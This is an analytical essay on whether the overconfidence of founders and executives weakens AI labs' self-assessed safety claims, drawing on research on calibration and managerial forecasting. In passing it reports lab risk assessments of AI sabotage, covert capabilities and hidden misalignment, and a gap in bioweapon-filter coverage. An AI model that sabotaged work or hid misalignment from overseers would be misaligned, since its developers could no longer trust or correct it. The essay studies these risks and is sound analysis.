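# Founder overconfidence and the reliability of AI labs' own safety claims

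## What overconfidence is, and what AI labs certify about themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish judgements of how dangerous those systems are. When a company concludes from its own tests that, for instance, its model poses a low risk of catastrophe, it is making a self-assessed safety claim. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim in full, because much of the evidence stays inside the company. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a founder has the final say on these claims, alone or with others, and research on founders and chief executives gives some reason to expect them to be optimistic. If they are, how reliable are their companies' safety claims?

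That depends on the kind of optimism, since "overconfidence" covers three separate errors, and on what exactly the company has certified.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is usually divided into three kinds, following *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which reviewed the psychological literature and found researchers using one word for all three. Overestimation means believing one's performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement means overrating oneself relative to others, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that one's estimate is right. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer. Those ranges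 contain the true figure less than half the time.

Suppose a lab estimates a 1% chance of a serious failure from its new model, gives a range of 0.5% to 2%, and thinks itself safer than its rivals. If the true chance is 5%, the lab has overestimated its prospects, because it put the chance of avoiding a serious failure at 99% when it was 95%. Whether it has also overplaced itself depends on its rivals' risk. If their risk is also 5%, the lab is wrong to think itself safer. If their risk is 10%, the lab is safer than they are, even though it underestimated its own risk.

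The range instead shows how sure the lab is of its 1%. One miss proves little, but a lab whose "90%" ranges miss far more often than one time in ten is overprecise. A lab can be overprecise without being optimistic. If the true chance had been 0.1%, the same range would still have missed it, and the lab would have been too pessimistic.

Overprecision can change a decision even when the central estimate stays the same. Suppose the lab holds back any model for which it cannot exclude a 5% chance of serious failure. If it estimates the chance at 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 2%, it releases the model, but it would hold the model back if it used a range that better reflected its uncertainty, such as 0.1% to 10%.

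Moore and Healy found that the three errors often do not occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own results but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they underestimate their results but believe they did better. Their explanation does not assume vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. A person's estimate of her own score is αm + (1 − α)y, where m is the score she expected before the quiz, y is her gut feeling afterwards, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the earlier expectation. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, but the quiz was hard, she scored 2, and her gut feeling is also 2. If α is one half, she guesses 3.5. She knows less about the others, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say 4.25. She has reasoned sensibly, yet she has overestimated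 her own score by 1.5 points and placed herself below the average.

If this finding extends from quiz-takers to AI labs, even an honest assessor with moderate expectations could overestimate the chance of making a very capable system safe, because the task is hard. That would not imply that a lab also believes it is safer than its competitors, so anyone who suspects overplacement needs separate evidence for it. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. The way a question is asked affects how much too narrow people's ranges are, but in the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, no way of asking made the ranges too wide.

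### Calibration, and why one rare event can hardly test it

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts and a known outcome for each.

A claim about catastrophe offers very little of this. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a failure this year at 1%, a critic puts it at 5%, and the year passes without one. The lab gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the critic gave it 0.95, so it favours the lab by only about 1.04 to 1. It would take about 73 independent cases without a failure to bring the odds to 20 to 1. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so even if each report counted as a fresh and comparable case, 73 of them would take at least eighteen years, and the models would have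 changed many times by then. A failure would be stronger evidence, favouring the critic by 5 to 1. But events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen, and nobody wants a catastrophe to settle the question.

The workable alternative is to score assessors on how well they predict things that happen often, such as the next model's test results or a safeguard's failure rate, and hope that the skill carries over to rare events. Even this is difficult when companies rate risks in words. If a company calls a risk "very low" without giving a number, outcomes can't show that its ratings were badly calibrated, because nobody knows what frequency it meant.

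### What the labs certify

A lab's safety claims come in three forms, and each settles a different question.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further review under a company's policy or a law. A threshold judgement decides whether a model has reached that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. The last is the most precisely defined. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects two years'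 worth of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because AI is doing the research. For example, if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies them by 81.

The evidence for such a judgement is partly opinion and partly test scores, which depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

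Anthropic has changed what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, the company committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Crossing a threshold still leads to stricter precautions, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever the stronger safeguards are missing.

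A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that accepts the argument goes ahead with that use. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a similar argument, an "affirmative case", once a model crossed the research threshold. It was to draw on what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what safeguards surround it, and the reasoning that connects these. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, but chose not to call it a "safety case". They explained that the term might imply they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, whereas they were only estimating the risk.

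Their distinction separates out the third product, the risk estimate, which describes how much danger remains with safeguards in place. It usually appears in a risk report, a periodic document in which a company estimates the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic's policy asks for an estimate for each kind of threat, an overall estimate, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk. The risk estimate bears on the decision whether to continue training and deploying models.

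In practice the products overlap. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured like a safety case. Eight claims support its verdict, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A mistake in any of them could weaken the final estimate.

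The headline risk estimates are verbal. Bowman and colleagues put the risk of sabotage by models in use in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model of 2026, Anthropic chose "very low, but higher than for previous models", while admitting to errors that would be unacceptable with stronger systems. By August the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings had risen to "low", a change that Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), linked to recent cybersecurity incidents. The ratings have risen, but the labels alone don't show whether "low" is twice "very low" or fifty times.

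### Who drafts, who reviews and who signs

At Anthropic, staff specialists carry out the assessment and draft the risk report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The 2025 trial report had four named authors and two named internal reviewers from a team whose job is to attack the company's safety arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it separately. Both reviews endorsed the report's conclusion but raised doubts about parts of the argument.

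The report then goes to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the policy, they jointly make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose similar dangers anyway. The responsible scaling officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Anthropic still listed this version as its current policy on 2 December 2026.

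Co-founders have filled both posts. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would succeed Sam McCandlish as responsible scaling officer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" and that he thinks safe AI is possible, adding, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also argues in the essay for slowing the field down, so he is hardly careless about the risks. Still, one of the two people who rule on the safety evidence founded the company on the belief that AI could be built safely.

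OpenAI's approval chain, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, also ends with the chief executive, co-founder Sam Altman. Staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides, under the oversight of a board committee. Altman was also directly involved in recruiting a head of preparedness, and warned that the job would be stressful, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*.

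The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. It did not give any founder a deciding role by name, although co-founder Demis Hassabis runs the company.

According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology directorate, the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. Under Anthropic's policy, the same people at the top judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to deploy.

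### False reassurance and false alarm

A safety claim can be wrong in two ways. False reassurance means that a company finds less danger than there is. It might place a model below a threshold that the model has crossed, accept a flawed safety case, or call a risk low when it is not. A false alarm means that the company finds more danger than there is, which also does harm. People lose the use of a system that was safe enough, and a careful developer may fall behind careless ones. Anthropic gave the second harm as its reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, arguing that if one company pauses and the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

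An optimistic founder can raise false alarms as well as give false reassurance. A founder who thinks too highly of the company's work may overrate its safeguards, but may also overrate its models and so believe they are closer to a dangerous threshold than they are.

Either error is possible in Anthropic's judgements about its research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's judgement in the summer was falsely reassuring about the threshold, though not about the danger. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on "what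 we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. If that forecast proves too high, the November determination will have been a false alarm caused by Anthropic's confidence in its own progress.

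People can also be too alarmed about risks. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated small risks to themselves, such as being injured in a terrorist attack or dying within the year. Judging a danger to oneself is different from judging a danger that one's own product creates.

False alarms and false reassurance are both hard to spot afterwards. When a company responds to an alarm with stronger safeguards and nothing happens, the alarm could equally have been false or justified. False reassurance can last just as long if nobody tests the safeguard. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how they failed to cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it made its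 earlier assessment, and it retrospectively changed that rating for the worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a technical blog's reading of the document. Overconfidence may have contributed, if the company trusted too much that the filters were running, but poor monitoring would have produced the same mistake even under pessimistic leaders.

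## How overconfident founders and chief executives are

Researchers have spent about forty years comparing business leaders' expectations with results, and how overconfident the leaders appear depends on the kind of overconfidence measured. Founders tend to overestimate their companies' prospects. Finance chiefs, whose forecasts researchers have tracked in detail, are about right on average but far too sure of their figures.

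### The odds that new owners give themselves

In *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to rate their business's chances of success out of 10. About two thirds had started the firm, and most of the rest had bought it. The average answer was 8.1. Four in five owners gave at least 7, and a third gave 10.

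Past survival rates were much lower than the owners' average estimate of 81%. In earlier American studies, 50% to 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands after about five years. The comparison is rough, because those figures include owners who sold at a profit. The owners surveyed had also been in business for a median of 12 months, and firms that survive their early months have better odds. In one earlier study, 34% of firms had gone after two years and 50% after five, so a firm that lasted two years had a 76% chance of lasting three more. In a less favourable study, 46% had gone after a year and a half and 71% after four and a half, so the survivors had a 54% chance of lasting three more years. The owners' estimate is too high by either figure, but by less than a comparison with all new firms suggests.

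The owners also rated the chances of "any business like yours", and the average was only 5.9. About 68% gave their own firm better odds than similar firms, 27% gave it the same odds, and 5% gave it worse odds. If the surveyed firms were typical, the two averages should have been about equal, so the 2.2-point difference is evidence of overplacement. Surviving the first year might justify part of the difference, but owners who had only just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

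The odds owners gave their firms had almost nothing to do with how well prepared they were. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the answers. Cooper and colleagues suspected that people talk up a choice once they have made it. Whatever the cause, an outsider who heard an owner say "9 out of 10" learned very little about whether that firm was sounder than others.

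### Founders compared with hired managers

Busenitz and Barney (1997), in *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*, surveyed 219 entrepreneurs and managers and found the entrepreneurs significantly more confident. FORRT's *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, a 2016 study with a wider and more recent survey, and counts it as successful. Daniel Forbes found the same difference in 2005 among 108 founders and hired managers who all worked at new ventures, so working at a young company does not fully explain the founders' greater confidence.

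The founder-led firms in the 1997 and 2005 surveys were only about two years old on average. Founders who still run a company when it is large might be different, since boards may replace those who fail to adapt. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, therefore looked at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed US firms, from 2008 to 2012. They compared founders with other chief executives on four measures:

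- the share of negative words in the chief executive's personal tweets
- the share of negative words in what the chief executive said on earnings calls, the conferences at which companies discuss their results with investors
- whether management's forecasts of earnings turned out too high
- how long the chief executive held on to stock options that were already worth cashing in

Founders appeared more optimistic on all four measures. They used substantially fewer negative words, and differences in company performance did not seem to explain this. Their companies were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that were too high.

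Some of the four measures are better evidence of overconfidence than others. A cheerful tweet is neither right nor wrong, so its tone shows optimism but not overconfidence. An earnings forecast can be compared with the company's actual earnings, so repeatedly forecasting too high indicates overestimation. None of the four provides much evidence about overprecision.

Annual reports allow a stricter test of tone, because researchers can follow the share price afterwards. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Through the eyes of the founder* describes such a test by Bradley Hendricks, Mark Lang and Kenneth Merkley. They scored 11,285 annual reports that US companies had filed with the securities regulator, about 30% of them from founder-led firms. Each score was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total. The founder-led firms wrote more positively. Positive reports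 were associated with higher share prices at both kinds of company, but with worse later returns only at founder-led ones. The founders' reports seem to have been more positive than the facts justified, and investors seem to have believed them at first.

The founder's optimism showed in annual reports even though accountants, lawyers and auditors work on them, much as several people work on a lab's risk report. It was weaker at companies that used one of the four biggest audit firms, faced a higher risk of lawsuits or had more analysts following them. That fits the idea that outside scrutiny restrains optimism, although companies with big auditors and many analysts may differ from the rest in other ways.

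### What an unused stock option reveals

The most widely used measure of chief executives' overconfidence is based on what they do with their own money. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate devised it in 2005.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares in the company at a fixed price until an expiry date. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, the option is "40% in the money", and the executive can buy at $100, sell at $140 and keep the difference. She could also wait in case the price rises further, but her job and much of her wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in well before the expiry date and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate reasoned that an executive who keeps waiting must expect the company to do exceptionally well. They classed chief executives as overconfident, or "Longholders", if they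 still held an option in its final year even though it had been at least 40% in the money when that year began.

Malmendier and Tate found that investment at longholders' firms depended more on how much cash was coming in, and that longholders were more likely to make mergers that destroyed value. Shareholders were also 33% more likely to sue companies with very confident chief executives, according to research by Banerjee that the Stevens Institute of Technology publicised. Banerjee attributed this to such executives making positive public statements that the facts do not yet support.

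However, people may hold an option for reasons other than overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) lists several. An executive who does not mind risk may want to put off paying tax. She may have protected herself against a fall in the share price by other means, or her board may not let her exercise the option. She may also know that the shares are undervalued, in which case her confidence is justified. But Malmendier and Tate found no evidence that executives who held on to their options earned more than they would have by investing in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

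Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Longholders are less able than other executives. A less able executive might misjudge when to cash in and make poor investments without being overconfident. The researchers used a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs, each based on a four-hour interview. Of these, 67 went on to run public companies, and nine of those were Longholders.

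The nine scored lower than the other chief executives on general ability. They had weaker analytical skills, listened less well, and were less open to criticism. The option measure may therefore be picking up incompetence, or less able people may be more overconfident, as psychologists have often found. Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing how well ability and being a Longholder predicted how closely a company's investment followed its cash flow. Both predicted it, and being a Longholder still mattered after they allowed for ability. They concluded that the measure captures some overconfidence, mixed with lower ability.

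That conclusion rests on only nine people, and the basic link between Longholders and investment was only weakly significant in this sample. The count also depends heavily on the definition. A common alternative counts anyone who holds an option they could exercise that is at least 67% in the money, even before its final year. It classed 25 of the same 67 executives as overconfident, rather than nine.

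Even if the measure works, it only detects overestimation. Longholders resembled executives whose companies forecast earnings that proved too high, but not those whose companies forecast a single figure instead of a range, which is a rough sign of overprecision. A board that screened out Longholders could therefore still appoint someone who was much too sure of her estimates.

### Ranges that are too narrow

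The best evidence on overprecision comes from Duke University's quarterly survey of finance chiefs. Between 2001 and 2011, respondents predicted the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should fall between the two figures 80% of the time.

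*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyzed more than 13,300 stock market forecasts by finance chiefs, who gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The return fell within the range only 36.3% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide. Based on past returns, they should have been about 42 points wide, and only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range wider than that.

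*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey data to 2017. From late 2011 onwards, the finance chiefs' predicted ranges contained the actual return 24.0% of the time, which brought the rate for the whole period down to 31.5%. But the finance chiefs were not overly optimistic, since their average prediction and the average actual return were both about 5.0%.

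The hit rates are less precise than one would expect from so many forecasts, because everyone surveyed in a given quarter is predicting the same market and one shock can make them all wrong. For example, none of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that included the following year's crash. The width of the ranges is better evidence, because it does not depend on what the market did during the survey. The respondents may also not be representative, since usually only 5% to 8% of those invited answered. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a separate study of fifty years of Japanese surveys, which found chief executives similarly overprecise.

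In the Duke data, finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. Their overprecision therefore seems to extend to their own companies, which they might be expected to know much better than the market. Their companies also tended to invest and borrow more, although Ben-David and colleagues could not show that overprecision was the cause.

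*The micro and macro of managerial beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) examines managers' predictions about their own companies. It uses a confidential Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which senior managers name five possible outcomes for their firm's sales growth over the next year and give each a probability. On average, their forecasts were not too high. But in a 2019 draft, Barrero calculated that the managers' probabilities implied a typical error of about 4 percentage points, while the actual error was about 18. The managers also overestimated how long recent trends would continue. For each extra point of current growth, they overestimated the next year's growth by a further 0.2 points.

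### Why feedback does not cure it

Finance chiefs correct their overprecision very little, even though making the same kind of forecast every year and seeing the result should make it easy to correct. Boutros and colleagues studied the many finance chiefs who answered the Duke survey repeatedly. After the market return fell outside a finance chief's range, her next range was wider by about 2 points on average. The ranges had started at about 12 points and needed to be about 41, so closing the gap at that rate would take about 14 misses. The adjustments also shrank with practice, from 3 points after the first miss to none by the ninth.

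In *Managerial Recalibration*, an earlier version of the work, Boutros, Graham and Harvey (2018) found that people narrowed their ranges further after the return had fallen inside them, even though the ranges were already so narrow that this was largely luck.

This stubbornness does not require anyone to ignore the evidence. In the model that Boutros and colleagues use, a forecaster has a belief about how much the market varies and revises it with each new return. In simplified form, the revision is:

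new variance = (n × old variance + error²) / (n + 1)

Here the variance is the square of the typical swing a finance chief expects (the standard deviation), and the error is how far her last forecast missed. n is how many past observations her old belief is worth to her, so it is larger when she is surer. Take two finance chiefs who both expect a typical swing of 5.5 points, the average in the survey, and whose forecasts both miss by 20 points. If the first treats her belief as worth 20 observations, her expected swing rises to 6.9 points, and her 80% range widens from 14.6 points to 18.3. If the second treats hers as worth 100, her expected swing rises only to 5.8 and her range to 15.4. Both have followed the rules of probability, but the second changes her estimate less because she was surer of it before the miss.

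The survey results fit this pattern, as the finance chiefs who were initially worst calibrated learned least from feedback. After a miss, the worst-calibrated 25% widened their ranges by only 3.2%, while the best-calibrated 25% widened theirs by 23.7%.

Biased memory may also help overconfidence persist. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in the same contest, with strong incentives to win, and learned each time how they had done against the others. They still overestimated how well they would do. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and managers with rosier memories tended to be more overconfident. Consulting a written record of past predictions would guard against this particular error.

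### Survivors, salesmanship and success

Founders' apparent overconfidence could come partly from how they end up in researchers' samples. Founders are a self-selected group. In *I think I can, I think I can*, Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2005) found that belief in one's own skills was the main driver of the decision to start a business in 18 countries. Studies of large listed companies then include only founders whose firms grew large. The option measure narrows the sample further, because an option is only worth holding on to if the share price has risen. Equally confident founders who soon went bankrupt are missing from these data.

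This selection can bias the results in either direction. It hides the worst mistakes, which makes confidence look more justified than it is. But the founders who remain have seen their optimism rewarded, and some may be better than average. Anyone who predicted from the start that a now enormous company would succeed was right, even if a thousand others predicted the same for other companies and were wrong.

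Salesmanship is a more serious problem for the comparison of founders with managers. A founder has to persuade investors, customers and recruits, and may sound more confident than she is. Tweets, earnings calls, earnings forecasts and annual reports are public and could contain deliberate exaggeration. How long executives hold their stock options is better evidence, because an executive who holds them too long risks her own money. The new owners in the 1985 survey also had little to gain by boasting to researchers. Overestimation by founders is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because the most public measures reflect both belief and promotion.

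Overprecision is harder to explain as an attempt to attract investors. The managers in Barrero's survey answered confidentially, and a finance chief is unlikely to win investors by telling a university that the stock market will return between 0% and 12%. Barrero found about as much overprecision in firms whose chief executive was a major shareholder, or came from a family of major shareholders, as in firms run by an outsider. Replacing a founder with a hired manager might reduce overestimation, but there is no sign that it would reduce overprecision much.

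Some founder-led firms have done very well, which might suggest that their leaders were right to be confident. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) covers 2,327 large US companies between 1992 and 2002, of which 361 had a founder in charge at some point. An equal investment in each founder-led company would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark. After allowing for the characteristics of the firms and their chief executives, Fahlenbrach still found an advantage of 4.4% a year. Founder-led companies also spent up to 22% more on research and development than other companies. An earlier study of 47 founder-led firms had found no overall advantage.

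Fahlenbrach's result is consistent with the finding that glowing annual reports from founder-led firms precede poor returns, because founder-led firms can do better than others as a group while those with the most glowing reports do worse than the rest. Founders' contribution is also hard to isolate, since a founder is more likely to stay when the company's prospects are good.

Even if optimism helps founders, good returns do not show that their forecasts were accurate. An investor might put the same amount into ten companies, each with a founder who is certain of success. If nine fail and the tenth returns thirty times the money invested in it, the investor triples her stake, although nine of the ten founders were wrong. Optimism can pay in business because investors can lose only what they put in but can earn many times that. A safeguard that works, however, brings no comparable gain to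 offset the harm from one that fails, and much of that harm may fall on people who never chose to take the risk.

### What carries over to judgements of danger

None of these studies asked leaders to judge how likely their products were to hurt other people. Founders may judge that risk more carefully than next year's sales, or they may overlook it more easily, and evidence about profits cannot show which. The three forms of overconfidence do not apply equally well to judgments about harm.

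Overprecision, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, is the form of overconfidence with the strongest evidence. Executives show it when they forecast the stock market, which they do not control, and their own projects, which they do. The same people tend to be overprecise about both, so it seems to be a general habit of judgement. It persists even when people learn each year how their forecasts turned out, and labs get no comparable feedback on their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. A reader therefore has good reason to treat a lab's stated range as too narrow, whatever its leaders' temperament.

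Correcting for overprecision can raise the overall risk even though the original estimate could be too high or too low, because a small probability can rise further than it can fall. The lab in the earlier example put the chance of a serious failure at 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 2%. If 0.5%, 1% and 2% are equally likely to be right, the overall chance of failure is their average, about 1.2%. If the three equally likely figures should instead have been 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, about three times as high, although the middle estimate is still 1%. This assumes that the lab is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, and that its 1% was a middle guess, not an average that already allowed for the worst cases.

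The case for overestimation is plausible but weaker. A founder who judges that the company's safeguards will hold is judging her own organisation's work, as she does when she predicts its earnings. But overestimation could also lead to false alarms if leaders of a fast-improving lab expect recent trends to continue for too long, as the managers in Barrero's survey did.

Overplacement is the kind of overconfidence we have least reason to assume in AI labs. The new owners who rated their firms above similar ones mostly ran ordinary businesses, nearly half of them in retail. Making a very capable AI system safe is much harder, and Moore and Healy found that people tend to rate themselves below others on hard tasks. A lab may still be wrong to believe it is safer than its rivals, but surveys of ordinary business owners are not good evidence that it is.

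When finance chiefs gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, the ranges contained it 31.5% of the time. The size of this error cannot be used to correct a lab's estimate of catastrophic risk. The long record of market returns shows how wide the finance chiefs' ranges should have been, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes.

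## How optimism is selected for and spreads through a company

Founders can be too optimistic as a group even when the population they come from is not. People who doubt that a project will succeed rarely start it, so those who do are mostly people who rated its chances highly, many of them too highly. The staff who join them have often made a similar choice, and they write the company's assessments of its own safety.

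### How unbiased people become overoptimistic founders

Suppose a certain kind of project has a 60% chance of ending safely. People's estimates of that chance average 60%, so as a group they are unbiased. The estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which puts about two thirds of them between 45% and 75%. Only people who put the chance at 80% or more start a company.

That cut-off is 20 points above the average, or 1.33 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 9% of people are above the cut-off, and their average belief is:

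60 + 15 × 0.164 / 0.091 ≈ 87%

Here 0.164 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and 0.091 is the share of people above it. The founders overestimate their chances by 27 points on average, although nobody in the population has a general tendency towards optimism.

The example overstates the effect because every project in it is equally safe, so every high estimate is a mistake. In reality, some people are hopeful because their project is better. Suppose the true chances vary between projects with a standard deviation of 9 points, and people's errors have a standard deviation of 12. The estimates still have a standard deviation of 15 points (9² + 12² = 15²), so the same 9% of people start companies and their average belief is still 87%. But real differences account for 36% of the variance in estimates (81/225), so about 10 of the founders' 27 extra points are justified. Their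 true chance averages 70%, and they overestimate it by an average of 17 points.

Hogarth and Karelaia (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, simulated people who had an unbiased but imperfect idea of their own skill and entered a market if they expected to profit. In a market where only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 84% of entrants failed when self-assessments were unrelated to skill, but only 8% failed when the correlation between the two was 0.9. Even when people underrated themselves on average, most entrants to this market overrated themselves. In a market where most people could succeed, however, the successful entrants were sometimes underconfident. Selection therefore makes founders overoptimistic mainly in fields where success is rare.

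Lazear, in *Overconfidence and Occupational Choice*, applied the same reasoning to how people choose occupations. He predicted more overconfidence in occupations where people find their own ability harder to judge. Hogarth and Karelaia expect overconfidence to be especially high after a technological change. If they are right, founders working on a new technology whose safety is hard to measure should be among the most overoptimistic.

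More accurate self-assessment is a better cure for this kind of error than making everyone less confident. In the simulations, lower confidence prevented some failures but also stopped more people from starting projects that would have succeeded, while more accurate self-assessment reduced both mistakes.

### Related selection effects

The same arithmetic applies when one person chooses among several options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if all her estimates are unbiased. Suppose a lab compares three safeguards that each have a 60% chance of holding, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the safeguard with the highest estimate will appear to have a 73% chance of holding.

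Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, moving less reliable estimates further. In the example where projects differ, a founder who knew how much the projects and the errors varied would reduce her estimate from 87% to 70%.

A founder may see no reason to make that correction. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, modeled people who start out with different beliefs and each choose the action they think most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. Unlike Smith and Winkler's decision-maker, who knows that her estimates contain errors, these people may know that others disagree with them and simply think the others are wrong.

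Van den Steen found that the same mechanism makes people too ready to believe they will outperform others and too sure of their estimates. It also leads them to credit success to their own choices and blame failure on circumstances. People who chose their own course of action could therefore show all three forms of overconfidence together, even though the quiz-takers that Moore and Healy described often showed some forms without the others.

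*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want the common good, the most optimistic person determines whether the action is taken. Suppose ten developers could each release a system with a 60% chance of a safe outcome, and each will release it only if she puts the chance at 80% or more. If their estimates are spread as in the first example, each developer has a 9% chance of releasing it. If they judge independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one will.

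Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people share their evidence, defer to the group, or raise their threshold for acting as the number of people who could act grows. In one of their models, a person who alone can act should do so whenever she estimates the benefit to be above zero. If four people could act, each should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. A lab can avoid the optimizer's curse by correcting its own estimates, but it cannot avoid the unilateralist's curse alone, because a less careful rival can still go ahead. If any of the ten developers could instead veto the release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the group would block too many safe systems.

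### Misjudging the competition

None of these models requires founders to misjudge their rivals, but the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo argued in 1999 that people do, based on a market-entry experiment that Danková and Servátka later repeated in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019). Players each received $10 and simultaneously decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight people. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and the entrants left without room lost their $10. The ranking was random in half the rounds and depended on a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, in the other half. Players also forecast how many people would enter, and learned their ranks only at the end.

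More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. Their forecasts of the number of entrants were mostly accurate, so Camerer and Lovallo concluded that players overrated their own skill relative to others'. Entry was highest among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason, which Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

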